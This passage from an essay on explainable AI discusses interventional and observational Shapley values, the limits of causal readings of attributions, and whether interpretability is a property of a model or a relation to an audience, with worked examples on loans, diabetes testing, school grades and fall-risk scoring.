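Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, stretch the phrase "true to the data" to cover attributions that a neural network estimates from a model's inputs and predictions, without access to the model. They acknowledge that these can't be the Shapley values of that model. If x₁ and x₂ were always equal, for instance, the models f = x₁ and f = x₂ would make identical predictions but have different interventional values. Their network instead estimates an average over the kinds of model it was trained on, which they defend as the only coherent target when a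 company keeps its model secret.

That may be so, but one of their motivating examples is a person refused a loan by a secret model. Chen and colleagues recommend staying true to the model in this situation. The applicant needs to know about the model that refused the loan, and an estimate of what a typical model would have done could be wrong about that particular model.

### Why neither version is a causal effect

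The name "interventional" is misleading because the intervention changes the model's inputs, not the things they describe. Suppose x₁ is the reading on an old barometer, x₂ is the true air pressure, and the model forecasts fair weather from the barometer alone. The interventional values of 1 and 0 describe the model correctly, but turning the needle by hand would not affect the weather, whereas air pressure does. The observational values of 0.6 and 0.4 are no better a guide to causes. Neither set of values would change if x₁ caused x₂, x₂ caused x₁, or something else caused both, provided the correlation was still 0.8.

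*CAS* (2026), which proposes a causal kind of attribution, sets out the difference in symbols. SHAP divides up f(x) − f_base, a prediction minus a reference prediction. A causal explanation concerns a different quantity:

E[Y(a₁) − Y(a₀) | X = x]

The causal effect of an action for cases like x is the expected difference in the real outcome Y between taking action a₁ and taking a₀. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same case, so an analyst can estimate the effect only with assumptions that SHAP doesn't check. The actions must be well defined, and the recorded outcome must be the one that the action taken produces. Among cases with the same measured features, those that got a₁ must be comparable with those that got a₀, and each action must have had some chance of occurring. The analyst also has to specify whether acting on one case affects the others.

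A better model would not solve the problem. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, against the doctor's instructions. In their simplified version, the test result is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where "diabetes" is 1 for the 15% of patients who have the disease and 0 for the rest. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. Consider a reading of 129. After a huge breakfast with 110 units of carbohydrate, this is the average reading for a healthy patient. After a tiny breakfast with 10 units, the average for a healthy patient is only 89, and 129 is what one would expect from a diabetic. So for a given glucose reading, a bigger breakfast makes diabetes less likely.

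Martin and Haufe calculate observational Shapley values for the probability of diabetes that a perfect predictor would give, and carbohydrates appear to lower it. Yet in their formula, breakfast is unrelated to who has diabetes. Both affect the glucose reading, and two unrelated causes of the same thing become associated once its value is fixed, which statisticians call collider bias. A good model should still use the breakfast information because it helps to interpret the glucose reading. A feature that is useful in this indirect way is called a suppressor. Its Shapley value does not show that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

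Martin and Haufe propose treating the other features as if somebody had intervened to set their values. Their version of the Shapley value replaces E[Y | Xⱼ, S] with E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)], where "do" marks the intervention. A glucose level set this way gives no information about breakfast or diabetes, so carbohydrates get a value of zero. This calculation requires a diagram of what causes what, which analysts generally can't get from observational data. An analyst who has the diagram already knows much of what people hope to learn from attributions.

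Causal misreadings are common enough that Sarpong and Commey list three from published applied research:

- A feature caused the prediction.
- Raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution.
- One feature is more important than another for the phenomenon itself.

They reject all three readings unless the analyst adds strong assumptions about how the data arose. The second misreading is wrong even as a description of the model. In the lender's scoring rule, each $1,000 of income adds half a point. If the average applicant earns $50,000, someone who earns $40,000 has an interventional value of 0.5 × (40 − 50) = −5 for income, yet another $1,000 would still raise their score by half a point. The barometer example shows the error in the third misreading.

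Rejecting outright the claim that a feature caused a model's output seems too strict. The inputs to a computer program cause its output, and interventional values describe how the output depends on them. However, a large value for a feature doesn't prove that the decision would have been different without it, since the other features might have been enough for a refusal.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper that is very critical of post hoc explanation, draw a similar line between the model and the world. They sort explanations into four types:

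| | Explanations of the model | Explanations of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | Correctly identifying causes inside the model | Correctly identifying causes inside the model, but wrongly implying that they are causes in the world |
| **Correlational** | Wrongly presenting correlations inside the model as causes | Presenting the model's correlations as explanations of the world |

Their main point is that post hoc methods explain the model by default. They accept that these explanations help developers find faults in models, but object to calling them explanations of disease or credit risk.

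In defence of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey argue that they fail when people use them for questions they were not designed to answer. On this view, an analyst who wants to know causes should build a causal model rather than blame SHAP. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it does not excuse how people promote the methods. Afroogh and colleagues observe that people in the field seek the trust of doctors and other experts, who mostly care about the world, and that words such as "reasons" and "decision factors" encourage a causal reading.

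The table has no place for a true statement about the world that somebody learned from a model, even a modest one about correlations.

### Learning about a phenomenon from a model

In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) attribute much of the confusion about explanation methods to mixing up auditing a model with learning about a phenomenon.

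An auditor is sceptical of the model and checks it against known facts or legal and ethical standards. Impossible inputs can help, because they may expose odd behaviour. A scientist who wants to learn from a model has to trust it to some extent, and should look only at properties that correspond to something in the phenomenon being modelled. Scientists need to audit a model, probably several times, before they can reasonably trust it.

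In traditional scientific models, each part usually stands for something. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine a researcher called Laura who wants to know how students' language skills relate to their skills in mathematics. Laura has real data from Portuguese schools, where grades run from 0 to 20, and begins with a straight line:

maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

A student with the average Portuguese grade of 12.55 has a predicted maths grade of 10.46. The slope means that students who score one point higher in Portuguese score, on average, 0.77 points higher in maths, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. If the assumptions behind the line are right, Laura can read the answer from the slope.

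Laura then trains a neural network on all the available features, and the mean squared error on new students falls from 16.0 to 8.9. The typical error is the square root of this, so it falls from 4 grade points to about 3. That is not a fair contest between lines and networks, since the line had only one feature to work with. The network's weights, however, do not individually stand for anything about students. Laura has to question the network as a whole, which takes five steps:

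1. Laura writes the question as a quantity. Here it is E[Y | Xₚ], the expected maths grade Y for a given Portuguese grade Xₚ.
2. Laura checks whether a perfect model could provide the answer. A perfect network would give E[Y | X], the expected maths grade given all the features. Averaging this over students with the same Portuguese grade gives E[Y | Xₚ], so the answer is yes, provided Laura knows how the other features vary with the Portuguese grade.
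3. Laura picks an explanation method that does this averaging. The right one is a conditional partial dependence plot. An ordinary partial dependence plot would combine each Portuguese grade with the other features of all students, including combinations that hardly ever occur.
4. Laura estimates the plot from limited data. Some grades have few students, so Laura adds six copies of the dataset with the Portuguese grades shifted up or down by one, two or three points. This reflects a judgement about how much grades vary from day to day and from teacher to teacher. Laura then averages the network's predictions at each grade.
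5. Laura works out how uncertain the estimate is. Some of the error comes from averaging over a limited number of students, and some from the difference between this network and a perfect one.

The plot shows that maths grades rise with Portuguese grades between about 8 and 17, where the confidence band is narrow. The band is wide outside that range because few students have such grades. Most of the uncertainty comes from the network, not the averaging. Even the wide band may be too narrow, because its width depends on the assumption that the training procedure would find the perfect model on average, which Freiesleben and colleagues admit nobody can test.

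Averaging the students' actual maths grades would probably work for Laura, and Freiesleben and colleagues do not claim that her example needs machine learning. Their method makes more sense when the features are easy to collect but the outcome is expensive to measure or lies in the future, because the model can then estimate the missing outcomes. They advise using a simpler method where it is more reliable.

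Their advice on Shapley values fits with that of Chen and colleagues. To learn how features and outcomes are associated in the world, they recommend the observational version, since the interventional one relies on unrealistic cases. But these methods only describe associations. If Laura wants to know whether extra tutoring in Portuguese would improve students' maths, she generally can't find out from the plot or the slope.

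An ordinary partial dependence plot does show a causal effect, though, if the model is good enough and the other features meet the backdoor criterion. Roughly, those features must account for every common cause of the feature and the outcome, and must not include anything that the feature itself affects. The ordinary plot was the wrong choice for Laura's original question because it breaks the link between Portuguese grades and everything else, which distorts a description of actual students. But breaking that link is the right way to calculate what would happen if somebody changed their Portuguese grade and nothing else about their background. To read the plot this way, Laura would have to argue that the records cover everything that affects both grades, perhaps including motivation, and no analysis of the network could establish that.

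### Link uncertainty

The school example required a lot of knowledge about the data but very little about the inside of the network. Sullivan (2019) argues more generally, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon with a neural network is a lack of scientific and empirical evidence linking the model to the phenomenon, rather than the network being a black box. Sullivan calls this problem link uncertainty.

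The pneumonia study supports this, since its asthma rule was readable but still misled people who didn't know how hospitals treated asthmatics. In later work, Sullivan describes opacity as largely a problem of connecting a model to its target. A scientist needs to know which high-level features the model relies on, but not the details of how it works. Explanation methods are still useful under this argument, because someone has to identify those features.

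Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* compares machine-learning models in science to toy models, which are deliberately oversimplified but can still teach scientists something. According to the summary of this view in Jensen's *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2025), a model with high link uncertainty offers only a "how-possibly" explanation, an account of how the phenomenon might come about. A ranking of leukaemia genes would offer only this kind of explanation until experiments confirmed that the genes matter.

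*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) builds on work by Sullivan and by Freiesleben and colleagues to defend post hoc methods in science. Oh responds to the objection that these methods describe only the model by arguing that scientists don't have to stop at the description. An attribution can suggest a hypothesis about a disease, which scientists then test on evidence from outside the model. The results help them choose better explanation methods, and they repeat the process. Oh also responds to the objection that post hoc explanations are only approximate, pointing out that many good scientific models are approximate too. An approximation can be acceptable if scientists say where it holds and check that it is reliable there.

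Oh also compares models with human experts, who often make good decisions but explain them inaccurately. Studies have found that what experts pay attention to often differs from the reasoning they report. This comparison doesn't support post hoc explanation much. People trust such experts for their record of good decisions, despite their explanations, so by analogy attributions would deserve the same suspicion as those experts' accounts.

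The argument about hypotheses is stronger. If an experiment confirms that a gene affects drug response, it doesn't matter that the idea came from an imperfect attribution. But then the evidence comes from the experiment, and the attribution is useful only if it leads to better experiments than a method that takes less work. The simulated leukaemia test is encouraging because both rankings beat chance. Oh sets a similar minimum standard by excluding methods that do no better than random attribution.

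### Attributions that follow the image

Some popular methods for explaining image models may have trouble meeting even a modest standard. One well-known success story concerns a model that told horses from cars. Researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a network's output back through its layers to the pixels, and the heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one class of photo, so LRP seemed to have revealed that the model was using it as a shortcut.

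Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether attribution methods would have highlighted the watermark even if it had not been a useful clue. They took 4,800 photos each of cats and dogs and trained networks to tell them apart under three conditions. In one, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so it was a useful clue. In another, half of each had it, which made it useless. In the third, no training photo had a watermark. They then ran five attribution methods, including two forms of LRP, on test photos with and without the watermark.

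If attributions reflect what a model has learned, the watermark should matter far more in networks that could use it as a clue, but the difference was small. Under all three conditions, pixels in the watermarked area got roughly twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about average importance when it was absent. Its presence in the test photo explained 45% to 67% of the variation in these scores, depending on the method. The difference in training between networks for which the watermark was a clue and those for which it was useless explained only 2% to 3%. The watermark got the most importance in the networks trained without watermarks. A simple edge-detecting filter, which doesn't involve a trained model, also highlighted it.

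Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The photos looked the same and the retrained networks were about as accurate. But with two of the methods, adding the watermark now lowered the importance given to the watermarked area under all three conditions. With a third method, it did so under two. A second study, which brightened and darkened 30,000 photos of animals and vehicles, found that four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brighter images, regardless of how the researchers had trained the network.

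The survey by Sarpong and Commey suggests a partial defence. One of the five methods, Integrated Gradients, multiplies a pixel's effect by the difference between that pixel and a reference image. Many implementations set every number in the reference to zero, which usually makes it black. Bright pixels differ most from black, so they score higher for the same effect. Sarpong and Commey say that a zero reference is almost always wrong for images, so the problem could be blamed on the choice of reference. But Clark and colleagues used the default settings of standard software, as many users presumably do.

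The study also tested only one kind of network and did not control how informative the rest of each photo was. All five methods gave slightly more importance to the watermark when it was a real clue, so training had some effect. The results don't apply directly to tables of named features, such as the loan and mortality data. This study, the breakfast example and the position paper with the four types of explanation share an author, Stefan Haufe of the Technical University of Berlin, so they are not independent criticisms.

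In the horse study, the watermark was more common in one class, but the researchers learned that by looking at the photos. Clark and colleagues exposed the shortcut in their experiment just by changing the test photos. Networks trained on photos in which most of the dogs had a watermark had an AUC of 0.92 on photos of the same kind, and 0.79 when cats and dogs were equally likely to have the watermark.

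## Is interpretability a property of a model or a relation to an audience?

Clark and colleagues could test whether their heatmaps of cats and dogs described the network correctly without showing them to anyone, because correctness does not depend on the viewer, but whether a heatmap helps someone understand the network probably does. Authors disagree about which of these criteria belongs in the definition of interpretability. Some treat interpretability as a property of the model, like its size. Others think a model can only be interpretable to someone. A few would rather ask what people want interpretability for, or which question they want answered.

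### Interpretability as a property of the model

Gambhir and colleagues come close to the first view when they define interpretability in terms of a model's "structural transparency". *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025), a paper on designing explanations, notes a similarly narrow usage, in which the term covers only a model's internal mechanics.

Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) divides transparency into three parts. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether an analyst can prove it will settle on a single solution.

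One attraction of this view is that a computer can measure some aspects of a model's form. An analyst fitting a lasso, for instance, chooses the coefficients β₁ to βₚ that minimise

average loss + λ × (|β₁| + … + |βₚ|)

The number λ sets the penalty for large coefficients. Raising it tends to push more coefficients to exactly zero, and the analyst can count the rest without consulting any users.

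Another possible measure is the length of the model's shortest description. This length depends on the language used, but switching from one general-purpose programming language to another provably changes it by at most a fixed number of symbols, whatever the model. That number hardly matters for a network with a billion unrelated parameters, but it may exceed the length of a ten-term formula. Description length therefore separates huge models from small ones better than it ranks the small ones.

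Lipton denies that any family of models is interpretable by nature, since a large enough linear model may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a short formula can mislead, because in a linear model of flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. These are good reasons not to call every linear model interpretable, but they don't refute the view that interpretability is a property of the model, since a model's size and choice of features are facts about the model.

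Cynthia Rudin, who has long urged data scientists to build readable models, looks for interpretability in a model's form, but the field determines which forms are useful. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin calls interpretability "a domain-specific notion" and doubts that an all-purpose definition exists. Sparsity often helps with tables of named features. In other fields, it might be more useful to require that the model obey a known physical law, or that predicted risk never fall as missed payments rise.

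### Hempel and van Fraassen

Philosophers of science had a similar dispute about explanation long before machine learning. Carl Hempel defended the objective side in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). In his best-known account, the deductive-nomological account, an explanation is an argument whose conclusion is the event to be explained. The premises must be true and must include at least one law of nature that the argument needs. For example, a pipe burst because water expands when it freezes, the pipe was full and sealed, and the temperature fell well below zero.

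Hempel knew that an explanation that satisfies one listener may baffle another, but he considered this a secondary, "pragmatic" matter. He compared explanation to mathematical proof, which can be valid even if a particular student finds it too hard. In their review of the philosophical literature, *Philosophy of science at sea* (2022), Beisbart and Räz write that Hempel saw understanding as a psychological by-product of explanation.

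Bas van Fraassen took the opposite side in *The Scientific Image* (1980). For van Fraassen, an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and the same words can ask different questions. He represents a question as

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the topic, the fact being asked about. X is the contrast class, the set of alternatives the speaker has in mind. R is the relevance relation, which specifies what sort of reason would count as an answer. The context in which the question is asked determines both X and R.

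Someone who asks why a lender refused an applicant may want to know why it refused this applicant rather than the applicant's sister, or why it refused outright rather than offering a smaller loan. They may also be asking about points in the scoring rule or about events in the applicant's life. "Because of the missed payment" could be a good answer to one of these questions and useless for another.

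*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) applies the contrast to AI. Non-pragmatic theories define an explanation as the correct answer to a question, while pragmatic theories define it as a good answer for an explainer to give to an audience. The paper favours pragmatic theories for AI because the demand for explanations comes largely from what users can legitimately expect. Hempel could accept this as a reason to care about audiences and still regard correctness as a separate matter.

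### Interpretability as a relation to an audience

Zhou and Danks argue in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks* (2020) that interpretability is a relation to an audience. They begin with a common argument that requiring intelligibility reduces accuracy. The intelligible models are a subset of all the models an analyst might use, so the best of them can't be more accurate than the best overall. Because the subset is usually much smaller, its best model will often be less accurate.

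The mathematics is correct, but Zhou and Danks object to treating intelligibility as a property that sorts models into I and the rest. In their view, intelligibility is valuable only if it helps people reach their goals, and different goals call for different information. Suppose a system computes f(x, y) = x² − y². A person affected by its decision mainly needs to know how changing x or y would change the result. An engineer who wants to alter the program needs to know whether it squares each number and subtracts or multiplies (x + y) by (x − y), even though both methods give the same result.

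Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, likewise recommend asking to whom a system is interpretable rather than whether it is. Murdoch and colleagues include the audience in their definition of relevancy. Their definition of a simulatable model also refers to the human "for whom the interpretation is intended", so even this apparently formal property involves an audience.

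In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), the philosopher Andrés Páez approaches the subject through understanding. Páez argues that black boxes generally can't be explained in Hempel's sense, which requires explanations to be true. Understanding doesn't require every detail to be true. A subway map distorts distances and tunnel paths so that passengers can follow it, but it has to show the right stations and connections. Páez adds that science students can hope to eventually master the best explanations in their field, whereas nobody expects a doctor or parole officer who uses a model to become a computer scientist.

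The most exact version of the second view comes from Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*. They say that something is explainable to an audience, in a given context, to the extent that an explainer can give the audience the information it needs to draw the right inferences for the purposes at issue. For instance, Mo may understand a fridge well enough to keep food fresh but not well enough to repair it. "Mo doesn't understand the fridge" is then true if the fridge has just broken down but might be false on an ordinary day, even though Mo's knowledge and the fridge's design are the same in both cases.

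The purposes in this definition belong to the people discussing explainability, and the audience need not share them. A regulator can therefore hold that a system should be explainable to patients so that they can contest its decisions, even if most patients don't want to. Nyrup and Robinson differ in this respect from authors who start with what the audience wants. Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup* (2026) announces a revised version of the framework, which also draws on research into AI literacy.

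Nyrup and Robinson apply their definition to a model built to predict whether patients with brain injuries would recover consciousness within 12 months. It was right for 88% of patients in a separate test. Its developers called it interpretable because it was a linear function of nine features, the features meant something to neuroscientists, and some of the results fitted earlier studies. Nyrup and Robinson accept these facts but say that whether the model is explainable also depends on the audience and the purpose. It is quite explainable to neuroscientists planning further research, but doctors deciding whether to use the model, or how to treat a particular patient, have to draw other inferences.

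### The argument and a test case

The reasoning behind the second view goes roughly like this:

1. A model is interpretable to the extent that a person can understand it.
2. Understanding something for a purpose means being able to draw the inferences that the purpose requires.
3. The inferences a person can draw depend on what that person knows and can keep in mind, as well as on the model.
4. Two people can therefore understand the same model to different degrees.
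5. A property of the model's form alone would be the same for both of them.
6. So interpretability is not a property of form alone but a relation between a model, a person and a purpose.

The argument is valid if "interpretable" means the same throughout, but a defender of the first view can dispute step 1. Glass is fragile because of its structure, even though we explain "fragile" by describing what happens when somebody drops it. Similarly, interpretability could be a feature of a model's structure that tends to help people in general understand the model. This reply works only if people are similar enough that one ranking of models suits nearly everyone.

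A small model is a good test of that. Suppose a hospital ward scores each patient's risk of falling with this invented formula:

score = decades over 60 + 3 × fall in past year + 2 × confusion + 2 × unsteady walking + 2 × sedatives + dizziness + poor eyesight + urgent toilet trips + drip stand − 4 × unable to stand

Every item after the first is 1 if it applies and 0 if not. The ward flags anyone who scores 7 or more. An 80-year-old who fell last year, takes sedatives and has poor eyesight scores 2 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 8.

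A statistician, a nurse and this patient could all work out the score, given time, but they would probably draw different conclusions from it. The statistician would wonder whether the weights for confusion and sedatives are reliable, since the two often occur together, and would want to check by refitting the model on slightly different data. Murdoch and colleagues advise against interpreting coefficients that fail such a check. But the statistician may not understand why being unable to stand lowers the risk.

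A nurse can explain that at once. Patients who can't stand seldom get up alone, so they have few chances to fall. The nurse also knows they are still at risk when staff move them. But a nurse with no statistical training might take the weight of 2 for sedatives as a measure of how dangerous the drugs are.

The patient can see that without sedatives the score would be 6, which is below the threshold. But the patient presumably wants to know whether giving up the sedatives would prevent a fall, and even with the formula, the statistician can't answer that without evidence about causes. The patient could be a retired statistician, so these roles are only a rough guide to what each person knows.

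Step 4 therefore seems right, although the three readers differ much more in understanding what the arithmetic means for patients than in following it. The test supports a relational account of domain interpretability more strongly than one of algorithmic interpretability. None of the three could take in a formula with 10,000 terms. Lipton accepts that what counts as a "reasonable" time to work through a model is subjective, but points out that human limits confine the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude.

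The formula also shows why a single ranking by length would fail. Without its last term, it would be shorter and perhaps easier for the patient to follow, but it would make less sense to the nurse because it would flag many patients who can't get out of bed. A defender of the first view could reply that the nurse still understands the arithmetic and has only lost confidence in the model. But if the purpose is to understand what the score means on the ward, the longer formula is better for the nurse and may be worse for the patient.

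### Where opacity comes from

People often talk as though a model is opaque because its users lack training. Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguishes three sources of opacity, and only one of them fits that description:

- Companies and governments keep algorithms secret.
- Most people can't read code or the mathematics behind it.
- Machine-learning models work at a scale, and in a way, that doesn't match human reasoning.

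A course in statistics would help only with the second source, a lack of technical knowledge. Secrecy also varies with the audience, since an employee can inspect a model that an applicant can't, but this is a difference in permission rather than ability. Scale affects even the engineers who built the model, so it best supports the view that interpretability is a property of the model. However, a model is too large only relative to what human beings can follow.

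Nyrup and Robinson add two obstacles to Burrell's list that can remain even when a model is public, simple and used by an expert. They imagine a system that predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images, using the simple rule that activity in a certain group of pixels makes a jam more likely. If the pixels show a road leading to the junction, the rule makes sense, and a traffic engineer can predict that it may fail when roadworks divert the cars. But nobody can connect the rule with anything they know about traffic if the pixels are scattered across several cameras.

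In a third version, the pixels show a car park in another part of the city. The engineer knows what the rule refers to but not why it works. The asthma rule posed the same problem for anyone who didn't know how hospitals treated asthmatics. Changing the model's form might solve the problem with the scattered pixels, but to understand the car park rule, the engineer needs to learn a fact about the city.

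### Asking about the purpose or the question

The philosopher Maya Krishnan would rather stop trying to define interpretability. As Beisbart and Räz report, Krishnan (2020) accepts that interpretability can help people justify their use of a model, deal with bias and combine a model's results with human judgement. But people can describe these goals without mentioning interpretability, so Krishnan concludes that they should pursue them directly. For example, a hospital could replace the word "interpretable" in a contract with requirements for similar error rates for men and women and a trial showing that nurses catch most wrong scores.

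Grote takes a related approach to medicine, treating opacity as a problem insofar as it may stop models from working in new settings or stop doctors from using them well. A project described by Nyrup and Robinson also gives Krishnan some support. Doctors using a tool to detect sepsis wanted to know what data it used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was for. They did not want an interpretation of what had caused the sepsis, because the treatment would be the same whatever the cause. The developers could learn what the doctors wanted without settling on a definition of interpretability.

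Beisbart and Räz call Krishnan's conclusion "too quick", because interpretability may be valuable in itself and may also, like money, be a useful means to many ends. The comparison with money is doubtful if Zhou and Danks are right that different goals require different information. The pneumonia study gives a better reason to keep interpretability as a goal, which is that a contract listing specific goals can cover only the failures somebody has thought of. The researchers found the asthma rule by reading the model, and it would have been hard to write a test for that problem before anyone suspected it.

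*Explanation for Whom?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, shifts attention from the audience to the question being asked. It opens with a developer and a regulator who carefully read the same feature-attribution plot and still disagree about whether it explains anything. The paper proposes that the record of a decision should be "hospitable", meaning that it should give a separate, marked answer to each of several legitimate questions, draw all the answers from the same decision, and show where they diverge. This differs from both searching for one best explanation and producing a separate explanation for each audience.

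For the 80-year-old on the ward, such a record might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What added most to the score? | Last year's fall, with 3 points |
| What could the patient change to avoid the flag? | Stopping the sedatives would lower the score to 6 |
| Would stopping them make a fall less likely? | The model can't show this |

The first two answers name different features, and both are correct. A single chart of contributions would answer only the first question, but readers might think it answers all three.

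This is close to van Fraassen's account. The lawsuit over race in Harvard admissions, which Murdoch and colleagues describe, shows how much the contrast class matters. An early analysis by the university gave a coefficient of −0.418 for applicants who were Asian and not from low-income families. In a logistic regression, that multiplies the odds of admission by about 0.66. Harvard's expert later accounted for more variables and found no significant effect, while the opposing expert argued that one of the more subjective factors, a "personal rating", itself seemed to hurt Asian applicants.

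The two analyses hold different applicant characteristics constant, so the disagreement is partly about which comparison is right. Murdoch and colleagues instead conclude that neither side's significance tests could establish causation. A record written to help its readers would have shown both comparisons and included a warning against a causal reading, but it could not have settled which question mattered legally.

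The main gap in the proposal is that someone has to decide which questions are legitimate, and Nyrup and Robinson expect ethical disagreements about this that no definition will resolve. Choosing the question also doesn't remove the need to consider the reader. A nurse and a patient may both ask what would avoid the flag, but the nurse may be the only one who knows which of the patient's pills are sedatives.

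### The objection from persuasive falsehoods

If the audience decides what counts as an explanation, a convincing lie might qualify. Suppose the patient asks why the ward has flagged them, and a screen displays worn slippers as the reason, even though the formula has no term for footwear. The patient finds this plausible and buys a new pair.

Critics made much the same objection to van Fraassen. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon argued in 1987 that even astrology could supply explanations under his theory, because he put no limits on the relevance relation. Páez is a pragmatist about understanding, but he rejects van Fraassen's theory because he thinks it lacks any sort of objectivity.

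Páez discusses work on "AI rationalization", in which a system gives plausible reasons in ordinary language that need not reveal how it reached its decision. Its developers defend this by pointing out that people also make up reasons after the fact, and that others still learn something from those reasons.

Zhou and Danks can reject some cases of this kind because they don't treat feeling satisfied as enough. They distinguish between a system merely seeming intelligible to someone and that person having good reasons to understand how it supports or frustrates their goals. But they accept that false statements can make a system more intelligible, and call this "a feature, not a bug". Their examples are mainly of simplifications that leave out irrelevant details, or of errors about conditions the user never meets.

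Those examples are reasonable, but the test Zhou and Danks propose is how information affects a person's success in reaching their goals. New slippers might well prevent a fall. The patient would then have reached the goal with the help of a false belief about the score, without understanding the score any better, so success at a goal can't be the whole test of whether someone understands a model.

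Nyrup and Robinson consider a harder case, adapted from Kitcher and Salmon. An AI system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and the relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. If the only purpose were to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not, a horoscope would count as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this result but point out that people nearly always want some accuracy too, and then the horoscope fails. They compare "good explanation" to "tall". A miner of 180 centimetres can count as tall when a basketball player of the same height does not, but this doesn't make tallness a matter of opinion.

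They also think that giving relatives only a comforting story would usually be paternalistic and perhaps manipulative, and they consider this ethical criticism stronger than insisting that astrology can never explain anything. They may be right, but if "explanation" can cover a story that has nothing to do with the model, a hospital that wrongly gives relatives a horoscope can still say that it explained the prediction to them. Patients and regulators would then need another word for what they had asked for.

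A simpler reply is to separate the parts of a good explanation. Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model. Whether a person can follow the explanation, and whether it is relevant to their problem, also depend on the person. The slippers fail on faithfulness, and persuasion can't change that. Murdoch and colleagues likewise require an explanation to capture "objectively" what a model has learned but leave relevancy to the audience. *Position* (2025), a workshop paper on interpretability as communication, similarly requires an explanation to be faithful to the model, understandable to the interpreter and effectively communicated.

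Páez also keeps as the first requirement that a simplified model of a black box be as faithful to it as possible. The simplified model's limits must also be fully disclosed, and both requirements have to be balanced against what the intended user can understand. So one can relax Hempel's demand for strict truth without accepting whatever an audience believes.

### How much the reply concedes

Under this reply, not everything about a good explanation depends on the audience, because faithfulness does not. This does not show that interpretability is a property of the model's form, since faithfulness is a property of an explanation, and a faithful description of a huge network can be as unreadable as the network itself.

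Faithfulness also has no definite value until someone specifies what the explanation is meant to describe. Each of the two versions of the Shapley value, for instance, is the correct answer to a different question. A rule that imitates the fall score may match it perfectly for patients who can stand but poorly for those who can't. The audience's purpose helps determine which patients matter and how much error is tolerable, but once those choices are explicit, the audience can't change the size of the error.

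The link between faithfulness and length gives the first view more support. For a given model, let e(k) be the smallest error, over a stated set of cases, of any explanation with at most k terms. For the fall score, e(10) = 0, because the formula is its own complete explanation. For a large neural network, e(10) may be high even with the best choice of ten terms. This definition does not refer to a reader. The model's form limits how accurate a short explanation can be, and that limit applies to any audience that can manage only ten terms.

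However, someone still has to decide what counts as a term. "Unable to stand" is one term to a nurse, but if a model received only readings from a pressure sensor in the bed, expressing it in those readings might take hundreds of numbers. For the same predictions, e(10) could therefore be high if the permitted terms are sensor readings and zero if they are the nurse's vocabulary. Rudin's point about domains applies here too, since the nurse's vocabulary comes from nursing and not from the model.

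## What do different audiences need to be told?

To write an explanation in a nurse's vocabulary, a writer has to know something about nurses. Most authors describe an audience by its role, which is a sensible start, but knowledge can vary widely within a role, and people in different roles often have the same questions.

### Roles

A developer builds a lender's model, and a validator checks that it is accurate and lawful. An operator enters the applicants' details, and a loan officer, who may be the same person, decides what to do with the score. The decision affects the applicant. Tomsett and colleagues use a similar list of roles in *Interpretable to Whom?* and add the people whose data trained the model, in this case past borrowers.

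The developer wants to know where the model goes wrong, and the validator wants to know whether it breaks a rule. The loan officer has to decide how much weight to give a score of 54. The applicant wants to know why they were refused and what they can do about it.

Other authors sort audiences by expertise, often on a single scale from novice to expert. In this approach, novices typically need teaching material and experts need tools for finding errors.

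Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to both schemes. A doctor and a patient are both "consumers" of a diagnostic model, and both use it to make decisions, the doctor about which treatment to offer and the patient about whether to accept it. But they need different explanations. Defining audiences by role also mixes up what people know with what they want. Developers get detailed views of single cases because they are trained to read them and have to fix errors, but an auditor with much less training may want the same views. The information someone needs will probably also change over years in the same role.

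A scale of expertise has its own problem, which is that it leaves out most of what people learn from experience.

### Knowledge and goals

Suresh and colleagues replace the single scale with three kinds of knowledge. Formal knowledge comes from courses and textbooks. Instrumental knowledge is skill with tools, gained through practice. Personal knowledge comes from living or working in a particular setting. It includes memories and values, and is hard to write down. People can have each kind in three contexts: machine learning, the field the data come from, and the "milieu" (the place where people use the model and the society around it).

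An invented radiologist who uses a model to find tumours in chest scans might look like this:

| Context | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Machine learning** | Has never studied how a network learns | Has used one diagnostic program | None |
| **Radiology** | Knows anatomy and disease | Has worked with scanners for 20 years | Remembers tumours that colleagues missed |
| **Milieu** | Has read little about unequal access to health care | Knows the hospital's booking system | Knows how local patients take bad news |

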